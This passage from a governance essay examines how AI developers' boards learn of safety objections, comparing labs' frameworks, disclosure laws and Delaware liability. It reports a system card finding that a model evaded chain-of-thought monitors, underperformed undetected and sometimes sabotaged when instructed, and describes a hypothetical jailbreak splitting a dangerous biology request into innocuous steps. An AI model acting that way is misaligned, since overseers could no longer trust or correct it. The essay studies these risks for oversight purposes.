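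The directors should also see the investigation itself. They will want to know which rule each researcher broke, whether the company had punished other people for similar breaches, and whether any of the three had an unresolved objection to a model at the time. If one did, the objection still needs an answer, whatever rule the researcher broke.

### Formal channels for disagreement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate routes for criticizing a risk report and for reporting suspected breaches of the policy. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously.

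| Channel | What staff can report | When directors hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feedback on risk reports | Weak methods, gaps in the analysis, missing evidence | Promptly after the officers approve the report |
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | Possible breaches of its safety framework | Every quarter, or promptly if the company confirms a breach with a material safety risk |
| The SB 53 process | Catastrophic danger to the public, or a breach of the statute | At least once a quarter |

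Anthropic's feedback route is the most useful of these for a director because staff can use it to disagree about whether a model is safe without accusing a colleague of breaking a rule. Directors should ask for the original comments, since a summary by the officers could soften them.

The noncompliance route has some good protections. Staff can report anonymously and choose among recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The quarterly update must cover complaints the company could not substantiate, so managers cannot keep a complaint from the board by deciding it has no merit. In February 2026, Anthropic widened the channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

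The framework has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, although he approves risk reports jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer. An executive who receives such a complaint will usually work under him. SB 53 handles this better by requiring the company to share complaints and its responses with officers and directors, except those accused. It also entitles the person who complained to a monthly update on the investigation.

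The statute's anonymous channel is also limited to concerns about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the statute's rules for developers. A researcher who thinks a test was badly designed may have neither kind of concern. The statute may not cover contractors who run many of the tests, or engineers who do no safety work.

None of these channels guarantees that an objection reaches the board before a launch. If a reviewer files one the day after a quarterly update, the directors might not see it for three months, and a model due out in ten days would have been public for most of that time. A developer can fix this by requiring that any open report about a model go to the board before the board or the chief executive approves its release.

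### Internal audit

Reports that pass through the officers can lose information before they reach the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes an internal team that checks how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. Most listed companies have a similar team.

Schuett distinguishes internal audit from testing models. The staff who build a model are responsible for its risks, other specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works. In the sample release, the auditors might find that the team's procedure required a biologist to review every test plan, and that no biologist had seen this one. They would not rerun the 300 attacks.

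Internal auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. This would suit staff who do not trust their managers but do not want to write to a regulator or a director they have never met. Outside evaluators can also help, particularly if they are allowed to publish what they find, but they leave when their contract ends and may never hear what staff say among themselves.

Schuett concedes that an audit team adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the quality of its people. Capture seems the most serious of these problems for an AI developer. If the chief executive sets the head auditor's pay, the auditor has little real independence, so the board should control the pay, the budget and any decision to dismiss. Finding the right people may be almost as hard as preventing capture, because few auditors can judge a dispute about biological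 weapons. They don't always have to, since an auditor with no training in biology can still check whether anyone answered a biologist's objection.

### Which objections should reach the directors

A board cannot hear every complaint. If 200 Anthropic employees read the complete risk report and each wrote half a page of criticism, the directors would receive 100 pages on top of the report and might miss the comment that mattered. Delaware law does not require the board to read them all, since Allen left the level of detail in a reporting system to the board's business judgment.

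Staff may also treat a route to the board as a veto, or managers may spend the week before each launch preparing replies to trivial points. Officers help by sorting complaints, but they often want to launch, so a complaint that threatens the date can seem less important to them than it is.

A fixed threshold would limit discretion over which objections reach the directors. The company should send them an objection before a release if it is in writing, comes from someone with relevant expertise, concerns a fact that could change the decision, and remains unresolved. This proposal is based on *Brehm* and the cases about officers, but no court has adopted it.

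Objections should reach the board in writing so that directors can read what the objector meant and the company can later show what the directors saw. A two-paragraph email is enough. If someone raises a serious concern aloud, the manager who hears it should write it down and ask the person to confirm the wording.

Whether someone counts as an expert should depend on the subject of their objection. A junior biologist may know more about a virus than the head of research, and a security engineer may know little about it. Companies will be tempted to equate expertise with rank, which would exclude many of the people who ran the tests.

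The requirement that an objection include a fact that could change the decision follows *Brehm* most closely. "We skipped the last round of tests to save a week" meets this requirement, but "we are moving too fast" does not. The objector does not have to prove the fact. Directors should see it if there is a reasonable chance that it is true and they would delay or restrict the release if it were.

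Managers could most easily abuse the last condition by declaring an objection resolved, so the objector should have to agree that it is. If the objector and management cannot agree after a real attempt, the board gets the objection with a reply of no more than a page. Some objectors will never be satisfied, so directors will occasionally take perhaps 15 minutes to read a complaint that should not have reached them.

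Some warnings should reach the board even if they miss the threshold. These include any credible claim that the launch would break the law, whoever makes it, and any pattern of similar reports, such as ten contractors separately reporting that the same filter fails, even though none of them is an expert. The packet should also give one line to each objection that did not qualify, so that a director can ask to read any of them. After each release, an internal auditor could check a few of these objections to see whether the officers are applying the threshold honestly.

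People should still be able to speak to a director privately. The hallway conversation about the test in India would not have met the threshold because nobody had written anything down.

### The two objections in the sample release

Suppose one of the two objections comes from a virologist on the safety staff. She tried a new method of attack on an earlier version of the model, breaking a dangerous request into steps that looked harmless, and got usable answers in two of five attempts. None of the 300 official attempts used this method. Management replied that the final version has better filters, but nobody has tested those filters against her method.

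Her objection meets every part of the threshold. It could change a vote, because the directors can learn nothing about her method from the 300 failures. They should read her note before they decide, and hear from her for 15 minutes without management present. Then they should have the company try the method on the final version, which would take perhaps two of the ten days. If the method fails repeatedly and she accepts the result, the objection is resolved. If it works, the company will have learned that the final version is vulnerable before an attacker does.

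The other reviewer, an economist, objects that the company should wait until all developers have agreed on common safety rules. The note is thoughtful, but it contains no fact about this model that the directors lack, so it belongs on the one-line list. A director of a public benefit corporation might well ask to read it and could be persuaded by it, but a board that voted without reading it would still have been informed.

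The directors should also check how many of the seven reviewers without a written objection are qualified to judge the biological safeguards. If only three of the nine reviewers know any biology, then one of those three objects to the release. The directors should ask what the other two think of her method, and whether they knew about it when they signed off.

Suppose instead that the chief executive had read the virologist's note and told the board that there were "no significant concerns". The directors would have a reasonable defence, because they had asked reviewers for their views and a trusted officer had misreported the answers. The chief executive would be in roughly the same position as Macmillan's executives, though with less obvious personal gain. In the sample case, management has disclosed that the objections exist, which partly protects the officers.

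## How the labs' published frameworks and disclosures compare

The public would probably never hear about the two objections in the sample release. The company could publish a long system card that covers the 300 failed attacks and the outside evaluation, contains no false statements, and leaves out the objections.

A developer's public documents show what the company has promised and what it has chosen to disclose, but outsiders do not see the materials its board receives. The public documents are therefore only indirect evidence of what the directors know. A company may give its directors far more or far less detail than it publishes in a system card.

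Directors can still use the public documents to learn which reports to ask for. If a company has promised to write a report, the report should exist, and a court would probably consider it reasonably available to any director who asked. Directors who know less about a model than a careful reader of the company's website would also struggle to argue that they were informed.

### What five developers promise and publish

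METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks, including Amazon and Microsoft. The table below covers five of them. "Promised" means the company has committed to producing the material, perhaps only for its own use. "Published" means anyone can read a recent example. "Not found" means the documents compared contain neither a commitment nor a recent example, which does not prove that the company lacks the material.

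The Anthropic column is based on the company's July 2026 policy and August risk report, and the OpenAI column on its two frameworks and the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The other three columns are based only on the frameworks of Google DeepMind (April 2026), Meta (February 2025) and xAI (August 2025). Reports on particular models could change some entries in these three columns to "published". Meta's and xAI's frameworks also predate SB 53, so both companies may promise more now.

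| What a board needs | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results with their limits | Published | Published | Promised | Promised | Promised |
| Safeguard tests | Published | Published | Promised | Promised | Promised |
| Outside evaluator's full report | Published for some sections | Sections in OpenAI's own card | Not found | Not found | Not found |
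| Remaining risk in absolute terms | Published, in words | Promised | Promised, but mixed with rivals' risk | Promised | Benchmark limits only |
| Alternatives and cost of delay | Not found | Alternatives promised if safeguards fall short | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Written dissent | Promised to the board after approval | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Incidents and noncompliance | Published | Published in part | Promised | Not found | Promised |
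| Delivery to the board before the decision | Promised for major marginal-risk arguments | Briefings promised to the nonprofit's committee | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Some of the gaps are reasonable. No company should have to publish what a 90-day delay would cost it, because the figure would be very useful to rivals. The gap in the last row is harder to excuse, because promising that directors will see the evidence before anyone approves a launch reveals no secrets.

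### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* provides for two documents that a board would want. Staff first compile test results into a Capabilities Report, with any context needed to interpret them. If the model reaches a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, the risk that remains and the limits of the evidence. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group before it makes its recommendation.

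OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not very independent of the company's leaders, who appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. Leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. A director who hears only that the group met learns little about whether anyone followed its advice, and should therefore ask for the recommendation itself.

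The framework deals with the board's role in two sentences. The Safety and Security Committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can review decisions or require reports, and the board may reverse a decision where necessary. But visibility into a process may not show directors its results. Two months earlier, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had described the committee's role more strongly, saying it oversees major releases and has the authority to delay them until safety concerns are resolved. The committee needs both reports to use that authority well, but the framework does not oblige anyone to send it either one before a launch.

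OpenAI's directors should be able to obtain the reports made to its advisory group easily, because the company promises to document them, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. A director who never asks for these records could therefore know less about a model than an employee who has read the summary.

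In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions are close to the withdrawal triggers that a board needs before it votes.

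This framework makes only the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, responsible for overseeing risk, and only for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to the Irish board and to the nonprofit's committee. The framework does not mention the board of OpenAI Group, the Delaware company that runs the business. Its incident procedure refers to "appropriate internal teams" and outside authorities, but not to directors.

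Neither framework clearly entitles OpenAI Group's directors to see the evidence on a new model, though they may still be informed, particularly as many of them also sit on the nonprofit's board. The directors could fix this by passing a one-page resolution that requires management to send them both reports at least a week before any major launch.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a one-paragraph section on governance. It mentions clear responsibilities, legal and safety reviews, and "escalation procedures", but does not name a board, a committee or an officer. Elsewhere, the framework assigns review of its updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.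 That seems fair, although Alphabet may have detailed procedures it does not publish.

Google DeepMind's approach to remaining risk would be harder for a director to evaluate. When it decides whether the risk from misuse is acceptable, it considers how well the safeguards work and what other public models can do. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons that its release probably adds little risk. A director who hears only that the remaining risk is "acceptable" cannot tell whether that judgment is based on the strength of Google's safeguards or the weakness of its rivals'.

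OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from rivals' models. The company will lower its required safeguards on this ground only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Directors could check whether the company has met these conditions.

Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the most serious threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two public models could already enable the same attack, Meta might reasonably conclude that its own model does not reach it. The senior leaders who decide on a release see the assessment of remaining risk, but the framework does not require them to share it with Meta's directors.

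xAI sets unusually concrete limits. Under its August 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as questions about biological weapons. It should also lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure. A director can at least check these numbers, which is more than anyone can do with a word like "acceptable". But they are lenient. At a 5% answer rate, someone who asked 14 independent questions would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The sample release, with no successes in 300 attempts, would pass easily, and its directors would still know nothing about the virologist's method.

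Microsoft's February 2025 framework comes closer to describing the information that decision-makers should receive. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates receive assessments of the model with and without safeguards, plus a written case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The framework also mentions board oversight in general terms. Microsoft could send the same papers to its directors with little extra work.

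### What a system card can tell a director

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached Critical, its highest danger level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A director should have asked which version of the framework governed that launch and whether OpenAI had made the expected update first.

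The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) candidly reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI adds that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to misbehave.

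According to the same overview, Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Directors should read this result alongside the finding that Astra can sometimes evade the monitor. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or both, and a monitor that the model can sometimes evade is a poor way to tell which. OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment, so Astra may well misbehave less, but a board should ask management how it ruled out less visible misbehaviour.

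The card also shows why the choice of measure matters. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a gain of less than four percentage points, but it cut failures by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. At the new rate, about 2,100 of every million attacks like those in the test would still succeed. A different test counts the model as successful only if it resists all of a given number of attempts to get harmful help from it. That result is closer to what a board needs, because real attackers make repeated attempts.

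OpenAI changed the card on three dates in its first month. One was September 9, six days after launch, when it expanded the discussion of limits to explain that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. The same day, it removed a chart comparing models on another measure, to reduce confusion. Another was September 22, when it corrected some health test scores because of a configuration error.

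Publishing corrections is a good habit, and a company that never did so would be more worrying. But a caveat published on September 9 does not help directors show that they were informed unless they had it before September 3. A company should keep a dated copy of what the board saw and tell directors about any correction that might have changed their decision.

OpenAI's Astra card includes sections on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. These sections are useful, but they are part of the company's own document and don't replace the evaluators' reports. The card's safety overview does not name who approved the launch or describe the alternatives the company considered. This is hardly a fault, since the card was not written for a board.

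A board packet should still include the draft system card. Management has to write it anyway, and directors should not learn about their own product from the published version. Directors could also ask what staff removed between the first draft and the last, because the most important sentence may be one that staff deleted, such as a statement that nobody had tested multi-step attacks on the biological safeguards.

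Releases can also come faster than board meetings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, 75 days after the card for Astra, so a board that met once a quarter might not have met between the two releases.

### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

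The study scored written commitments, which may differ from practice, so its scores do not measure how safe the companies are. A framework could score low for omitting a procedure that the company routinely follows. The scoring also involves judgment, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that the study scored.

The comparison between companies is more useful than their absolute scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a framework would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion.

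| Part of the framework | Best practices combined | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is largest for governance, where the companies have the least excuse. Nobody yet knows how to measure some dangers well, which limits any company's risk analysis. But a company can already appoint a risk officer or write down who can veto a launch, and it can copy the procedure from another developer or a bank.

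The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The study also found that most companies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto, and that phrases such as "may consider" often qualify important steps, including a pause in development. A risk executive, internal audit and clear decision procedures would normally bring a problem to the board. Where they are missing, directors depend more heavily on what the chief executive chooses to tell them.

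Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Directors cannot check whether a model's remaining risk is within the limit if the company has never set one. A board could set the limit itself, for example by resolving that the company will not release a model if staff put the chance of a catastrophe above 1 in 1,000 a year. People could disagree about the number, but the company would have to debate it before a launch instead of afterwards.

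### What California, New York and the EU require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a large developer's framework to describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model and how internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

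The company may withhold material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it withheld as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework.

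SB 53 does not require a company to send any of this to its board before a launch. In the sample release, the transparency report would have to cover the 300 attempts and the outside evaluator's involvement, but probably not the two objections or the cost of waiting. Directors who received everything the law requires companies to publish would therefore still lack several facts they need.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's SB 53 more closely, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days. A board should hear about such an incident no later than the regulator does, so a company that gives managers a week to tell the directors needs to shorten that deadline before the Act takes effect.

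The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

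Under that chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to proceed, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the developer made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. It must also include or link to outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. Of the documents the three regimes require, the Model Report comes closest to what a board should read before a vote.

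The Code also requires a company to assign oversight of these risks to a committee of its management body or to a suitable independent body. It does not require that body to approve releases, and OpenAI meets the oversight requirement for EU purposes through its Irish subsidiary's board. As a result, European officials may receive a fuller account of a model than the directors of the Delaware company that built it. The directors could get that fuller account by asking for a draft of the Model Report, which staff must write anyway.

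These laws do not change what Delaware requires of directors, but they make the material easier to obtain, which makes it harder for directors to argue that it was not reasonably available.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic used about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its investor prospectus to describe threats to its business, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

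Two of Anthropic's more specific warnings matter to a board. Anthropic disclosed that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a model that misbehaves when used inside the company could undermine that work. It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

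Most of a company's directors have to sign its registration statement, so Anthropic's directors could hardly claim later that they hadn't been told what it disclosed. They already know of a general reason to doubt a good result on an alignment test. They should ask whether the company's ability to measure alignment has declined since the last model, and how staff would know if it had.

Nolan also reports a warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Directors therefore cannot rely on insurance to cover the worst case in the outcome table they should see before a launch.

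The prospectus is a poor guide to any particular release. Its warnings that something "could" happen give no probability, and a company has a legal incentive to list every danger it can think of, which makes the serious ones harder to pick out. Securities law also bases disclosure on what matters to a reasonable investor, while a director of a public benefit corporation has to consider people who own no shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public.

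Unlike readers who find the filing's warnings wild, Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to look as normal as possible to investors. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the directors have told investors that the business depends on the activity that makes its models hardest to check. The board would then have good reason to ask for evidence on internal use as well as on launches.

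### A public register of decisions

The labs' public documents mostly describe models and procedures, and seldom show who made a particular decision or who objected to it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish both. A company would first publish a map of its governance, naming who can stop a system and who answers for approving it. It would then record each important decision before acting on it.

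They require each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They care most about how many decisions changed after a challenge, and they do not treat the number of stops as a score.

The full record would go to an outside supervisor, and the public would get a summary. Here is what the record might look like for the sample release, including the virologist's objection and a two-day delay to test it.

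| Stage | Full record | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The 300 attempts, their methods and the outside evaluator's report | A record exists |
| Challenge | The virologist's name and note, with management's reply | One challenge before the decision |
| Decision | Each director's vote and reasons | The board postponed its vote; the chair's name |
| Ability to stop | Who can withdraw the model, and how quickly | Date of the last withdrawal test |
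| What followed | Results of testing her method on the final version | The decision changed after the challenge |

An outsider would learn more about the quality of the board's decision from the summary's few lines than from 200 pages of test scores.

The proposal fits Delaware law fairly well. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision, not its outcome, by asking whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. They warn that judging outcomes would make people act like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing sick patients. The business judgment rule protects directors for much the same reason. The Disney court also thought a good written record would have left nothing to litigate about what the committee knew.

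The proposal's requirement that a person, rather than a committee, own each decision fits less well, because a Delaware board acts by collective vote. The table names the chair as a compromise. A company could instead name the officer who recommended the release and list how each director voted.

A more practical difficulty is that the outside supervisor does not exist yet. Under the proposal, one company can take the first step alone by publishing, and supervision would come later through contracts and laws. Until then, somebody has to read the full records, or keeping them will become a formality. The board's safety committee is the obvious reader, and an embedded evaluator could check a sample each quarter.

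The company's lawyers would also worry about lawsuits, because a stockholder suing after a disaster would first ask for any record that someone overrode a warning. The lawyers might therefore edit the entries until they revealed as little as Blue Bell's minutes. But keeping no record is worse for careful directors, because the warning would probably still exist in someone's email, while the directors' reasons for rejecting it would not exist anywhere.

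### The case for secrecy

A company has good reasons to keep parts of such a record private. A description of how testers got past the biological safeguards would help attackers, and the dates of upcoming decisions would help rivals. Staff may also speak more frankly if they know their words will stay within the company.

Even a short summary can reveal too much. If the sample company announced that someone had challenged its biological safeguards and that the board had overridden the challenge, the announcement would show attackers where to look for a weakness. The proposal lets a company withhold part of the summary if it states the reason and the period, so the sample company could publish those details after fixing the weakness.

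The argument about frankness is harder to assess. Some people do write more honestly in private. But Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names out of the public summary, which removes much of the risk to a junior researcher. Only those who overrode a warning would lose their privacy, and they are usually senior enough to defend the decision.

A trial would need fairly few resources. A developer could keep full records for its next three releases, show them only to its directors and an embedded evaluator, and publish the summaries six months later. By then it would know whether staff had started writing blander objections, and whether any decision had changed because someone had to sign for it.

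## What a court could do if the board was not informed

Suppose the directors in the sample release vote yes without reading the virologist's note, and her method works on the final version. Six weeks after the launch, users share the method online. The company takes the model down for 60 days, which costs it $900 million in lost sales and legal bills. A stockholder who sued for damages would probably lose before trial, even if the directors had been grossly negligent, so critics can fairly ask whether the duty of care has any force.

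### What exculpation covers

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute. It allows the exculpation clauses that free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. These clauses have since become "ubiquitous", according to Vick, in *Cooking Caremark?*

The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. It therefore protects a director who carelessly skims the board packet, but it may not protect one who refuses to read it for fear of finding a reason to delay the release.

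The clause limits only damages, so a court could still issue an injunction against a launch. That would be the most useful remedy for a dangerous model, because it could prevent the harm. To get one, a stockholder would have to show that the claim would probably succeed, that money could not repair the harm, and that this harm outweighed the harm from delaying the launch. The stockholder would also have very little time, because a developer may announce a model on the day it releases it, whereas companies usually announce a merger weeks or months before it closes.

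Only directors could have this protection until August 2022, when an amendment extended it to certain officers, as Mintz's *Elimination of the Duty of Care In Delaware?* (2022) explains. JD Supra notes that the extension covers only direct claims, in which stockholders sue over their own losses, and that an existing company needs a vote of its board and its stockholders to adopt it. *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis?* adds that officers get no protection in a suit brought by the company or on its behalf.

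A bad release mainly harms the company, so the officer clause would seldom help a chief executive who approved one. *Sticky Charters?* (Frankenreiter and Talley, 2026) found that surprisingly few companies had adopted the clause more than three years after the reform, but this makes little difference for model releases. At a developer whose chief executive decides on releases, the person deciding has the least protection, and could owe damages for gross negligence when the board would not.

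Exculpation does not protect directors from liability under federal securities law. Directors can be liable under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement for a share sale is materially misleading. An outside director's main defence is that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. This test is stricter than gross negligence, but it concerns what the company told investors, so it would matter to a release only if the company had misdescribed its models, testing or safeguards.

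### Anthropic's charter

Anthropic's charter very probably contains an exculpation clause for directors, because such clauses are standard. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier version of the charter as "all standard corporate stuff" apart from a few provisions, mostly about the trust. Neither that post nor loops, writing about the September 2026 version, mentions an exculpation clause, and the post's author admits to lacking the background to spot a hidden loophole.

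*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five charter and bylaw documents among the prospectus's 33 public exhibits, so a stockholder's lawyer can check the wording and whether it covers officers.

The exhibits also cover indemnification, a company's promise to pay its directors' and officers' legal costs. Delaware law lets a company pay for a director's defence against a suit brought on the company's behalf, but generally not for the settlement or judgment, since the company would be paying itself. Insurance usually covers the settlement or judgment.

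### Who may sue over the sample release

Trans Union's stockholders sued over a loss of their own, the low price they got for their shares. In the sample release, the company lost the $900 million, so the claim belongs to the company. A stockholder can bring it only as a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. The stockholder must have owned shares when the board voted and must keep them until the case ends.

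A claim that the directors failed to balance the interests of people affected has an extra ownership requirement. Under section 367, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. SoftwareSeni, a company blog, gives the threshold as 2% or $2 million without mentioning that the second figure is only for listed companies. The sample company is worth $200 billion, so its stockholders would need $4 billion in shares if it were unlisted, rather than $2 million.

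At Anthropic the threshold is now fairly low. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a disclosure of the chief financial officer's share dealings, lists sales at about $90 a share in late November. At that price, $2 million is about 22,000 shares, which a modest investment fund could easily hold.

Section 367's ownership threshold should not apply to an ordinary claim that the directors were uninformed, because the section covers only suits to enforce the balancing requirement. The company might argue that a complaint about danger to the public is in fact such a suit. No Delaware court appears to have decided this question for a model release.

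### Where the claim would probably fail

A board normally decides whether its company sues anyone, including the directors themselves. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must either ask the board to sue, which is called making a demand, or explain why asking would be futile. Most make no demand, because the board can usually refuse it.

In *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a case about Facebook's board, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder must show futility by pleading specific facts that at least half the directors could not judge the demand impartially. That is true of a director who gained personally from the alleged wrong, who faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or who is not independent of someone in either position. The court also held that a claim covered by an exculpation clause does not create a substantial likelihood of liability.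 An exculpation clause therefore protects directors from damages and usually also keeps the case from going forward.

Suppose the sample board has seven directors, so the stockholder needs to disqualify four. The chief executive may be disqualified if a large bonus depended on the launch date, and so may a director whose consulting firm relies on the chief executive's contracts. The other five are retired executives and academics with nothing to gain, and the stockholder must still disqualify two of them.

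The plaintiffs would have to allege that the directors acted in bad faith. Their best evidence is that the directors knew about two written objections, had ten days to read them, and read neither. A judge would probably see this as carelessness, perhaps gross carelessness, and dismiss the case. The suit could go ahead if the minutes showed that the directors knew the launch would violate the company's framework under SB 53, because they would then face a real risk of liability for knowingly letting the company break the law.

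If the case survived, the stockholder would still have to show that the vote caused the loss. This is easier here than in *Clovis*, where the drug might have failed whatever the board did. Testing the virologist's method would have taken two days. If a 90-day delay costs $1 billion, a two-day delay costs roughly $22 million, far less than $900 million. The directors would answer that the engineers might not have fixed the weakness before launch, and that the court should subtract what the model earned in its first six weeks. If nobody had ever found the weakness, the company would have had no loss to recover, however little the directors knew.

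The stockholder could sue just the chief executive, whom exculpation does not protect as an officer. But that suit could go ahead only if the same four directors could not judge it impartially, and a board of mostly independent directors usually can. The claim against McDonald's head of human resources failed for this reason.

This barrier disappears if the release bankrupts the company, because a bankruptcy trustee takes over the company's legal claims and can sue without the old board's permission. The directors would keep their exculpation, but the chief executive would have to defend the decision on its merits. A chief executive's legal exposure is therefore greatest after the worst outcomes, although no individual could pay more than a tiny part of the loss.

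### How stockholders find out what the board saw

A stockholder has to plead these facts before the court will order the company to hand over documents in the lawsuit. Section 220 of the corporation statute partly solves this problem by letting stockholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, if they have a credible basis for suspicion.

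Stockholders were able to bring the leading oversight cases because they had inspected company records. A Blue Bell stockholder used the company's minutes to show that the board had hardly discussed food safety. Boeing stockholders obtained more than 44,000 documents, including internal emails.

Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, partly to limit what Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) calls "vexatious books and records demands". The amended section gives stockholders access to specified formal records, including board and committee minutes, materials given to the board or a committee in connection with its actions, and directors' independence questionnaires. Stockholders must describe their purpose and the records they seek with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

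A court can order more in two situations. If the company lacks records such as minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, possibly emails. The court can also order other specific records if the stockholder shows a compelling need for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. Few stockholders will meet that standard without having already seen the documents.

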